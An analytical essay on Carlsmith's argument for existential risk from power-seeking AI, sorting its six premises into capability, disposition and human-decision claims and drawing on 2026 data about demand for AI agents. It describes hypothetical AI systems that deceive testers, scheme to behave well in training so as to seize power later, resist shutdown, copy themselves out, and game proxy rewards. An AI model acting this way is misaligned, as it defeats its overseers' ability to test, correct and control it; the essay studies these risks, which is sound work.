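# Sorting the premises of the power-seeking AI argument into AI capability, AI disposition and human decision claims

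## The six premises and three kinds of claim

According to the power-seeking argument, advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. In outline, people build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and some of those systems have objectives their designers did not intend. Because power is useful for nearly any objective, the systems try to gain it, and people fail to stop them in time. Joe Carlsmith set out a leading version of the argument in a long report he made public in April 2021, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

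Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so a reader who rejects his conclusion can identify the premise where the disagreement starts. But two readers may give the same premise a low probability for different reasons, one because they expect AI systems to be less capable than Carlsmith does, and the other because they expect firms to be more careful. Telling these readers apart requires sorting the premises by subject.

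### APS systems, misalignment and instrumental convergence

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, including what would happen if someone tried to switch the system off.

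AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans with a model that covers only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it writes the plan to select actions that promote some objective. An APS system can also consist of several programs. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with modest components that separately generate plans, predict earnings, and predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. The combination could be an APS system even though no component is one. Carlsmith deliberately defined APS systems to include some that fall short of "superintelligence", and he concedes that some systems that meet his definition might not be very threatening.

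Carlsmith uses "misaligned behaviour" to mean unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. If a trading program aims to make money but loses it through a bad forecast, the loss is unintended but not misaligned, because the fault lies in the program's competence rather than its objective. Much misaligned behaviour does not threaten civilisation. In Carlsmith's example, a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns sends power to only one of them during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. His argument concerns misaligned power-seeking, which would occur if the system hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations or resisted attempts to take the grid away from it. A system is "fully" aligned in this respect if no physically possible input would cause such behaviour, and "practically" aligned, the standard his premises use, if no input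 it will actually receive does.

The hypothesis that links flawed objectives to power-seeking is called instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system's misaligned behaviour includes strategic planning towards problematic objectives, we should by default expect misaligned power-seeking too. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective, and a strategically aware planner can recognise this. Carlsmith gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

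The hypothesis conflates two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The first does not establish the second. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Even Goal Pursuit is not enough for the argument, since agents might pursue power in modest amounts. The argument requires agents that would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

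Carlsmith anticipated part of the objection. He replied that human restraint depends a lot on circumstances: people live among others of similar strength, under laws, with few easy opportunities to gain power. Most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, even though they would not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. He also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, for instance if ordinary training produces systems that never consider power-seeking plans, and he lists this step among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. So the two agree that power is useful but differ over how readily a misaligned planner would seek it and how far it would go.

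### The premises and their product

Every premise in the table is about the world by 2070, and every one after the first takes those above it as given.

| Premise | Content | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
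| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to develop APS systems that would be practically aligned, as regards power-seeking, than ones that would not be but are still "superficially attractive to deploy". | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways and with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total). | 65% | 13.5% |
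| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows, taken together, until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The names are those on the form that reviewers of the report filled in with their own probabilities. The multiplication is the ordinary rule for the chance that several things all happen:

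P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%.

Carlsmith's 40% estimate for Alignment Difficulty is conditional on APS systems being feasible and people having strong incentives to build them. In an appendix, he also tries a shorter argument that leaves out Incentives. There he gives the alignment premise 35%, because without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would be tempting enough to deploy. Together the two figures imply a probability of about 15% for worlds where APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. The 15% is rough because the inputs are round numbers. But it shows that the probability of the alignment premise depends partly on what people have reason to build, even though the premise sounds like a claim purely about engineering.

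He supports some of his figures in much more depth than others. For Timelines, he relies on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research, and invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He leaves a 20% chance that Incentives is false, mostly because specialised systems might do the work and leave little need for strategic planners. He finds Alignment Difficulty hard to judge. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, but practical alignment depends on the circumstances a system actually meets, and he thinks testing will reveal many problems early unless a system actively deceives its testers. His reasons for doubting High-Impact Failures are warning shots (smaller failures that give people time to react), limits on what the misaligned systems can do, and everyone's strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. A trillion dollars is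 about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control, and he gives Disempowerment only 40%. He admits he has not thought very much about Catastrophe.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for the six premises gave overall probabilities of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit every premise. He also worries about the multi-premise format, because people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the product, and they may fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises had come true.

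In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six separate figures unchanged. Anyone comparing his estimates with other people's premise by premise therefore still has to use the 2021 numbers, which multiply to a total he no longer holds.

He kept the higher figure when he cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Oxford University Press published in 2025. Announcing that version, Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the risk at "greater than 10%" within his lifetime. The same summary adds to the premise that he expects the incentives to apply to "many actors, of widely varying levels of social responsibility". His argument therefore involves the people who will decide whether to build and deploy from the start, and he does not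 expect them to be equally careful.

Thorstad takes his wording of the premises from the 2025 version, but he adds labels, calling the first premise Possibility and the fourth Power-Seeking, and states each premise unconditionally. Stating them unconditionally is harmless for his purpose, which is to test the arguments for particular premises, but it would be a problem in a calculation. Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true only if the premises are independent, and Carlsmith's figures of 35% and 40% show that he does not think they are.

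### Could, would, and who handed over the keys

The premises make claims about what AI could do, what it would be disposed to do, and what people will decide. Much of the discussion fits the first two kinds. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with related claims of its own. One is that some systems will know what they are and will be able to tell training from real use, which is a claim about capability. Another is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, which is a claim about disposition. Before listing the premises, Thorstad summarizes the argument in one sentence, saying that artificial agents with many different goals "will be motivated to seek power" and will thereby disempower humanity. This summary suits a paper about instrumental convergence, but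 on its own it would lead a reader to think the argument was only about AI's abilities and motives, whereas his list also includes human decisions.

Carlsmith's six premises do not divide into claims about AI capability and claims about AI disposition, because most of them also involve human decisions. Timelines is mostly a capability claim, although "financially feasible" implies someone with a budget. Incentives fits neither category, because it concerns the incentives of people who might build APS systems. Alignment Difficulty is partly about AI disposition, but whether a system is "superficially attractive to deploy" depends on how developers see it. High-Impact Failures is about systems that someone has already chosen to deploy. Disempowerment depends partly on whether governments and firms contain the damage in time. Catastrophe is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be.

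Anyone who sorts the premises only into capability and motive has to put Incentives in one of the two, and will probably choose motive, because "incentive" sounds like a word for what drives an agent. They would then mistake evidence about profits and military competition for evidence about the objectives of AI systems.

The premises can be sorted into three kinds of claim. A *capability claim* is about what AI systems can do, whether or not they would do it. A *disposition claim* is about what they would do, given the chance, because of their objectives or tendencies. A *human decision claim* is about what developers, users, firms or governments will choose, including how they respond after something goes wrong.

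Suppose the owner of a small firm worries that his bookkeeper will empty the safe. She could steal the money because she knows when the safe is full and how to make the books balance afterwards. That is a claim about capability. She would steal it if she had access and expected to get away with it, which is a claim about disposition. The claim that the owner gave her the keys is about his own decision, which studying her skills or character won't explain. Perhaps he never checked her references, or he checked them and hired her anyway because she asked for low pay and a rival firm was about to make her an offer.

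The theft depends on the bookkeeper's capability, his disposition and the owner's decisions. An honest bookkeeper with the keys won't steal, and a dishonest one can't if the owner never lets him near the safe. The owner also keeps making decisions after the first banknotes go missing, when he can change the locks or persuade himself that he miscounted.

Carlsmith uses a similar comparison. He writes that misaligned behaviour is less like an employee giving a bad presentation and more like an employee stealing from the company. This separates incompetence from bad objectives, but it leaves out the decision to give the employee access. Carlsmith discusses human decisions later in his report, where he asks why anyone would deploy a system that will end up seeking power. His answers include profit, prestige, mistaken beliefs about how safe the system is, and the fear that a competitor will deploy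 first. These are all facts about people, though a deceptive system could cause the mistaken beliefs. Several premises combine more than one kind of claim in this way and count as mixed premises.

A disposition claim is about what a system would do given the chance, so it can be true even if the chance never comes. The bookkeeper may be disposed to steal and still retire without ever having held the keys. Similarly, an AI system may be disposed to seek power in some situation even if its developers never put it in that situation, or never release it. Whether the situation arises is a separate matter, which a human decision often settles.

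Catastrophe is mainly a *value claim*, a claim about how good or bad an outcome is, so it needs its own label. Someone could accept the other five premises but reject this one, for example because they think the AI systems would go on to create a good future. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely. He objects to humanity losing power unintentionally, but leaves open that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right if people make an informed choice to do so.

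## Asking whose choice or property makes a premise true: the Incentives premise

It is safer to sort a premise by what would make it true than by its wording, which can be a poor guide to the kind of claim it makes. The test has three steps.

1. Name the subject of the claim. It may be an AI system, or it may be the people who build, buy, use or regulate AI systems.
2. Ask what would have to change for the claim to become false: the AI's abilities, its objectives, or people's choices.
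3. Check the answer by holding two of these fixed and varying the third. If the claim can switch from true to false, it depends on the one that varied.

The claim that a shop's chatbot will never give out customers' addresses can be true because of a decision by the shop, even though it looks like a claim about the chatbot's disposition. If the shop has never connected the chatbot to its customer records, the claim is true however willing the chatbot would be to share the addresses. In another shop, where the chatbot can read the records and refuses to share them, the same claim is true because of the chatbot's disposition.

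### Varying the AI's objectives

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) words the Incentives premise in its opening pages as "strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems", but says only "build" when it later gives the premise a probability. Either way, the premise is about whoever might make or use such a system, such as a drug company or an army.

We can check this by varying APS systems' objectives while holding fixed what the systems can do and what people want and believe. If every APS system anyone could build were benign, a drug company would still want one that could plan and run its research. Incentives would therefore be true, although the argument for catastrophe would fail at a later premise. The company would want one just as much if the same systems were secretly power-hungry.

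Now imagine a world where collections of simple programs do all the same work at a lower price. Hardly anyone there would have a strong reason to build an APS system, so Incentives would be false even if every possible APS system would grab power at the first opportunity. In both worlds, the systems' objectives don't affect whether the premise is true.

This result depends on holding people's beliefs fixed. If the drug company learned that its research system would steal from it, the company would have less reason to build the system. But the system's objectives would weaken the incentive only because the company knew about them and cared about the consequences. A company that misjudged its system, or expected other people to bear the damage, would be as keen as before. Carlsmith uses "incentives" to mean something closer to demand, or what people will pay for, than to the reasons a company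 really has, whatever it believes.

An incentive is also only a reason to choose something, and people sometimes decline to act on strong reasons. Carlsmith notes that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. He adds that someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. The Incentives premise belongs with the human decision claims because it is about what people have reason to choose, though it doesn't establish what they will do.

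### Three meanings of "incentive"

Writers use the word "incentive" in at least three senses, including these two. A *developer incentive*, the kind the Incentives premise is about, is a reason for people to build or deploy a system, such as profit or military advantage. An *instrumental incentive* is a reason for an AI system to seek power because power would help it reach its other objectives. Carlsmith also uses the word in this second sense when he introduces instrumental convergence in the same report.

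Carlsmith later added another use of "incentive" in a 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking. There he sets out what it would take for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful and unintended ways. The system must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth having. It must also meet "incentive prerequisites", so its options and motivations must together make seeking power the better choice overall. Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work was too vague on this point. One of a system's motivations may favour gaining power while its other motivations, and the risk of failure, favour carrying on with its work.

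He illustrates this *overall incentive* with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting about $10 million. Success would mean lying and stealing, then living abroad under another name. If she failed, the police might catch her. Whether the theft is rational for her depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job.

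The money would be useful to her in any case, which gives her an instrumental incentive. Her overall incentive also depends on things the company controls, such as how well it guards the payment system and how much it pays her. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can try to shape an AI system's motivations but can also shape its options, for example through better security. The system's overall incentive therefore depends on its disposition, its ability to succeed, and human decisions.

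Suppose a developer starts monitoring everything its AI system does on the company network. The system would now be more likely to fail if it tried to copy itself to outside computers, so its overall incentive to try falls. Its instrumental incentive stays the same, since the extra computers would still help it. The developer incentive may rise, because customers will pay more for a system they believe is under control.

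The instrumental and overall incentives nearly coincide when an AI system is so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many different routes. Carlsmith thinks much of the older literature had this extreme case in mind. Such a system has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a route that its other motivations permit, so even a slight instrumental incentive might be enough to give it an overall incentive to take over.

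### Usefulness, available techniques and by-products

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith assumes that people will have strong incentives to automate work such as science, engineering and military planning. He argues for a narrower claim, that automating this work will push people towards systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness, and gives three reasons for it.

He puts the most weight on usefulness. Selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions by predicting their results, often in new and complex situations that leave little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness helps because a system that deals with people needs to understand what is going on around it. Even a program that only answers questions might do better by planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

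The available techniques might also favour APS systems, even for tasks that do not need them. Many useful tasks come with little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to train one general system that plans and has a broad picture of the world, and then adapt it to each task. Developers commonly train AI systems on huge amounts of internet text, which makes it hard to keep them from learning about their own situation.

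Finally, planning might arise as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. If developers train a system hard enough to predict text, it may start making plans internally because planning helps with prediction. The developers might not expect this or be able to tell that it had happened. Several simple programs might also interact in ways that together form an agent nobody designed.

Carlsmith counts all three grounds as "incentives" and explains this usage with an example about flammable tables. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and using flammable wood is the only way, or the cheapest way, to make one. Carlsmith would then say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers might value a fireproof one at least as much.

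On this usage, Incentives can be true even if no customer wants a planning system. If planning is what makes a system useful, customers do want it to plan. If developers build planners because of the available techniques, they may know that the systems plan but have no other option as cheap. And if planning arises as a by-product, developers may sincerely believe they have built a system that doesn't plan.

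In all of these cases, somebody has to want tables and somebody has to decide to make them. But if someone invents a cheap fireproof wood, the carpenter no longer has an incentive to make flammable tables, even though his customers want what they wanted before. The Incentives premise therefore also depends on capability claims, because it matters what different kinds of AI system can do and how much they cost to build. The by-product ground may depend on disposition as well. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes between a system that can plan and one whose plans drive its behaviour. Training might produce the ability to plan without the tendency to act on it.

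The Incentives premise is mainly about human decisions, since it would be false if nobody wanted AI to do work such as science or war. But Carlsmith's 20% chance that it is false rests mostly on a technical doubt about whether that work needs AI systems that plan, rather than on people losing interest in automating it. Someone who gives the premise a low probability may therefore have no particular faith in human restraint.

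How to weaken the incentive also depends on which of the three grounds holds. If planning is useful in itself, developers who avoid it give something up, and a less cautious rival can profit. If developers build planners only because they have no better technique, researchers might remove the incentive by inventing a better one, and customers would lose nothing. If planning arises as a by-product, developers who want to avoid it first need a way to detect it.

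### The case for simpler systems

Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect an economy that runs mostly on AI other than APS systems, drawing heavily on an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness. Specialised systems may need less of either, just as a factory worker can do one job well without understanding the whole business. Most AI systems in 2021 lacked at least one of the two properties, and this may indicate what kind of system will matter economically. People might also avoid APS systems because they are dangerous or because they might deserve moral concern, though Carlsmith doubts that everyone would be equally scrupulous.

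He is also wary of assuming that an AI system must plan to do a task because humans do. His impression is that such predictions have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed with little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

A modular design, in which many limited programs share the work, counts against Incentives only if the whole does not amount to an APS system. In Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive, the whole does amount to one. Modular designs are also attractive because people can keep some of the work, including oversight, for themselves. But Carlsmith expects pressure to remove these people as AI systems get faster and humans slow everything down.

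Garfinkel thought modularity deserved more attention. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he suggested defining APS systems to exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. He thought comparisons with large institutions might be more useful for understanding such a network than comparisons with human psychology. His definition would make Incentives harder to satisfy, because people could automate more of the economy without building anything that counted as an APS system. Carlsmith hesitated to adopt it because he did not want readers to conclude that modular AI would raise none of the problems he described.

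Garfinkel still accepted the premise, giving it the same 80% probability as Carlsmith did, but the argument from available techniques was the main one he found convincing. In his view, systems that plan are not inherently more useful than systems that only learn from experience. A version of AlphaGo that could not plan would eventually match the standard version if it played enough games. But real-world experience is scarce, so developers will often find it much more efficient to let systems simulate the results of their actions.

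He was less sure that planning would arise as a by-product. He thought that a simple feedforward network, which passes information in only one direction, could not develop planning at any size, but that networks that feed earlier states back into later ones might. He suggested that the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more "time to think". This question is about how the technology works, so studying what customers want could not answer it.

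Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel mainly meant a way to improve a system by letting it learn from simulations. Carlsmith meant something a trained system does when it decides how to act, and he thought some tasks basically required it. One of his examples is arriving on a new planet and working out, within a fixed time, how to build a car from whatever materials are there.

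Carlsmith and Garfinkel are closer than this suggests. Nobody can learn by trial and error how to build a car on a planet they have only just reached, so planning is useful there because experience is lacking, which is Garfinkel's reason. Carlsmith treats this as a case of usefulness, while Garfinkel puts it under available techniques. Since Carlsmith's table usage covers both, the disagreement makes little difference to whether Incentives is true.

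### Demand for agents in 2026

Carlsmith thought the AI systems of 2021 were weak evidence against Incentives. By 2025, he thought that existing AI agents already met many of his conditions for agency and motivation, and that developers were deliberately aiming for most of these conditions because a good AI assistant or employee would have to meet them. So existing systems are no longer evidence against incentives to build APS systems, at least as far as planning is concerned.

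Companies now sell such agents on a large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It sells a chatbot, a coding agent and Claude Cowork, an agent for businesses, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before.

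These totals include the chatbot, so customers spend less than this on agents. Much of the demand probably comes from programmers. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting its business customers. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that users of Anthropic's enterprise product who do not write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic also relies on Claude, which wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

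The figures are good evidence that developers have strong reasons to build agents. They are weaker evidence about APS systems, which must also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power. We also can't tell from the figures which of Carlsmith's grounds explains the incentive. People who pay for a coding agent want working code, and they might pay just as much for a program that produced it without planning. Someone would have to compare planning and non-planning systems on the same tasks at similar cost to tell whether the incentive comes from the usefulness of planning or from the techniques available.

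In a November 2026 study of large American companies, PYMNTS found that 89% used agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. This suggests caution about deployment more than weak demand for planning, since Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner includes systems that can only answer questions.

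Deloitte's survey of 501 executives further supports the case for simpler systems. Only about 15% reported using several coordinated agents at scale, according to Inc. Russia. Another 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were testing a small number. Companies were expanding mainly in low-risk, repetitive work that pays off quickly, such as customer support. Specialised systems may be good enough for much of that work.

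Carlsmith's suggestion that danger might put people off has some support too. Tim Chang, an executive at the security company Thales, sees customers hold back where they have not worked out how to use agents safely, according to IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026). Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. But Anthropic still took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although the first risk factor in its filing, quoted by Mint, is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Its customers evidently put up with some misbehaviour, though they might react differently to a system trying to take power from them.

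Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). It also has to keep up with its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. In his view, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow down on its own. That gives it a strong reason to build more capable agents even if its customers would be content with simpler ones.

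## Splitting the premises that mix kinds

The Incentives premise is mainly about human decisions, though it also raises a technical doubt. The other five premises are harder to assign to a single category. High-Impact Failures, for instance, would be false if developers kept every flawed system in the laboratory, but also if the systems they released never tried to gain power. This problem can be solved by splitting each premise into smaller claims until each claim depends mainly on one thing: what AI systems can do, what they would do, or what people choose.

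### Timelines

Timelines is true if, by 2070, people know how to build APS systems and somebody could afford to build one. The first condition, knowing how, is a capability claim. It does not depend on whether anyone wants such a system or what objectives the system would have. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith cites forecasts of technical progress, such as a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. The model gives "transformative" AI a more than 65% chance by 2070.

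Whether an APS system is affordable depends on its price and the buyer's budget. The price is a technical matter, because it depends on how much computing, data and skilled work the system takes. The budget is a human matter, but Timelines only requires that someone could pay. It would still be true if a government could afford an APS system but refused to buy one.

A human decision could still make the Timelines premise false. Carlsmith expects people to become able to build agents that rival or surpass them "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". If governments agreed in 2030 to stop the research, and kept to it, perhaps nobody in 2070 would know how to build an APS system. Someone who gives Timelines a low probability may therefore doubt that the technology can be developed by 2070, or may expect a ban.

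Whether AI systems could win a struggle for power is a separate capability claim that belongs under Disempowerment, not Timelines. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel proposed a simpler definition, on which an APS system can accurately predict that certain actions would bring it lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that he had meant to measure advanced capability against the world of 2021. People may have strengthened their defences by the time APS systems arrive, so a system that would have been formidable in 2021 might gain little.

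### Alignment Difficulty

This premise compares two engineering tasks. It is true if building a practically aligned APS system is much harder than building a misaligned one that people would still be tempted to deploy.

The answer depends partly on which objectives training produces, and that is a disposition claim. Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect objectives that developers didn't intend. Developers often reward a proxy, something that usually but not always accompanies what they want. When developers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success may not be enough, because training selects systems that score well, whatever objective leads them to do so. Carlsmith describes a system that learns to escape from mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit.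 It may learn to look for green arrows, and in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will go to the arrow.

Garfinkel doubted that flawed objectives would usually lead an AI system to seek power. He imagined trainers who penalise a system for anything close to violence, and also for walking through the only fire exit in its training environment. The system learns to avoid only that particular exit, so it uses the fire exits in a new building, but it still refuses to hurt anyone. Such a system is misaligned but does not seek power. He also pointed out that no normal way of making trousers produces trousers that explode. He thought it an open question whether a useful AI system that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane that crashes.

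Carlsmith finds the examples useful, but he worries most about a case they leave out, in which a system behaves well in training because it plans to gain power later. Its trainers would reward the good behaviour and so strengthen the scheming behind it. He grants that this is a fairly specific story, but says he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. So far, he and Garfinkel are arguing about dispositions.

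The premise also depends on the inputs that people let a system receive. According to Carlsmith, developers must give the system objectives that cause no misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and they and other decision-makers must keep its inputs within that set. The larger the set, the less they need to restrict the inputs. A system on an isolated computer might therefore be practically aligned while an identical copy with access to a firm's bank accounts is not.

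How much people can control a system's circumstances depends on what the system can do. In Carlsmith's example, denying a contractor access to the company bank account works only as long as the contractor is bad at hacking.

#### Where the cost of safety belongs

Building a safe system can also be harder because safe methods may take more money or time, or produce a less capable system. AI researchers sometimes call these drawbacks an "alignment tax", which does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of claim. Suppose developers know only one reliable way to build a practically aligned research system, and it takes ten times as long as the careless way. Then somebody finds a shortcut that produces exactly the same system as quickly as the careless method produces a flawed one. The premise may now be false, although the safe system has the same abilities and objectives as before and developers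 still want the same things.

A claim about the cost of safety is separate from disposition and human decision claims, though training outcomes and research budgets both influence the cost. Safety would cost nothing extra if ordinary training always produced harmless objectives, but two engineers who agree about what ordinary training produces can disagree about how expensive it would be to fix. People also decide how much to spend on safety research, which may lower the cost over time, but on any given day a developer can only decide whether to pay the cost, not how high it is.

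The cost is more like the price of an APS system in the Timelines premise, because both depend on what people can build with the techniques they have. It fits best with the capability claims, labelled as a capability of the engineers. Without the label, a reader might mistake optimism that safety methods will be cheap for a belief that AI systems will be weak.

Carlsmith expects a safe system to be harder to build because safety is an additional requirement, just as a plane that flies safely in all weathers is harder to build than one that flies at all. He also thinks AI presents unusual difficulties, because developers can train systems without understanding how they work, a system may try to deceive the people testing it, and a bad enough mistake may leave no chance to try again. The premise requires the safe system to be *much* harder to build, though, and his first, general reason shows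 only that it will be harder.

#### Looking good enough to release

A flawed system counts towards the premise only if it looks good enough for someone to want it, so whether it is "superficially attractive to deploy" is a matter of human judgement. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, Carlsmith expects them to struggle to make a profitable robot. He doesn't expect lots of robots to kill people's cats.

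Stricter buyers and regulators therefore make the flawed system harder to build, because it has to pass more demanding checks. If people checked systems well enough and refused any whose safety remained in doubt, the premise would be false even if ordinary training usually produced bad objectives.

Multiplying probabilities for these components would be a mistake, because the premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. Better objectives and tighter control over inputs make the safe system easier to build. Stricter standards make an attractive but flawed system harder to build. Any of these changes narrows the gap in difficulty, and any one of them could close it if it were large enough.

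### Why people might deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith puts most of his reasoning about these judgements in a chapter called "Deployment", though none of his six premises has that name. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the chapter comes between "Alignment" and "Correction". The form Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers follows the same order. Reviewers could comment in its alignment section but weren't asked for a probability there. The question about Alignment Difficulty comes at the end of the next section, on deployment.

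Reviewers therefore gave a probability for Alignment Difficulty just after considering why people might release flawed systems. High-Impact Failures also involves deployment, because it is about systems already in use. Someone who reads only the names of the premises could easily miss deployment's role. It is even easier to miss in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, whose four-step version of the argument goes from capable systems through misaligned goals and power-seeking to disempowerment without mentioning a decision to release anything.

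Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point when a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the real world. The influence can be indirect, as when people follow the system's instructions. He treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, though developers often extend a system's influence gradually.

Carlsmith begins with an objection to his own argument. If engineers could not build reliable planes, people would stop flying, so we would not expect constant crashes. Unsafe products are also bad for business. Carlsmith puts the direct cost of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. And people who release a sufficiently dangerous AI system put themselves and their families at risk. So he needs to explain why anyone would release one.

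#### Deploying without knowing

Developers may not know that their system is misaligned. They may have tested it too little or with poor tools, or they may have judged badly. A system can also behave well on every test, without deception, and then misbehave on inputs that nobody anticipated. This is more likely if the world is changing quickly, or if the system gains new knowledge and abilities while in use.

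The system may also deceive its developers. If its objectives extend far enough into the future, it has a reason to pass their tests, because deployment would give it more influence. It might even appeal to its testers' moral concern about how they treat it. Carlsmith expects people to catch the first clumsy attempts, as adults catch children's lies, but a much more sophisticated system would be harder to catch. If the deception worked, the developers' false belief would come from both the system's disposition to deceive and its ability to do so.

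#### Deploying anyway

Other developers may know or strongly suspect that a system is dangerous and deploy it anyway. They might expect to make money or cure a disease before anything goes wrong, expect the system to misbehave only rarely or on a small scale, or think they could contain it. Carlsmith counts the resulting power-seeking as "unintended" even if the designers thought it highly likely, though he admits this is not a principled choice. Counting it this way keeps the most reckless deployments inside his argument, because by his definition only unintended behaviour can be misaligned.

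He compares the incentives to those behind climate change, because the developer gets the profit while much of the possible harm falls on other people, including future generations. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI disaster could hurt the developers badly and immediately, whereas people who emit carbon usually suffer little from their own emissions. But each deployment may add only a little to the overall risk, and these small risks add up. Some people will also risk death for power, glory or a cause.

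Safety work takes time, so a careful developer that fears losing a race may cut it short, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs too. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, but they have not all abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and pressure from customers.

As more developers become able to build APS systems, it becomes more likely that at least one is overconfident or indifferent to the harm. Developers who spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

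Carlsmith's most vivid example is a species of chimpanzee that scientists engineer to be much cleverer than humans. The scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees do not care about helping people and would take power if it got them more food, but they can design vaccines and win elections for their clients. When a new pandemic breaks out, people will be under strong pressure to use them, and anyone who refuses may lose to a rival who uses them.

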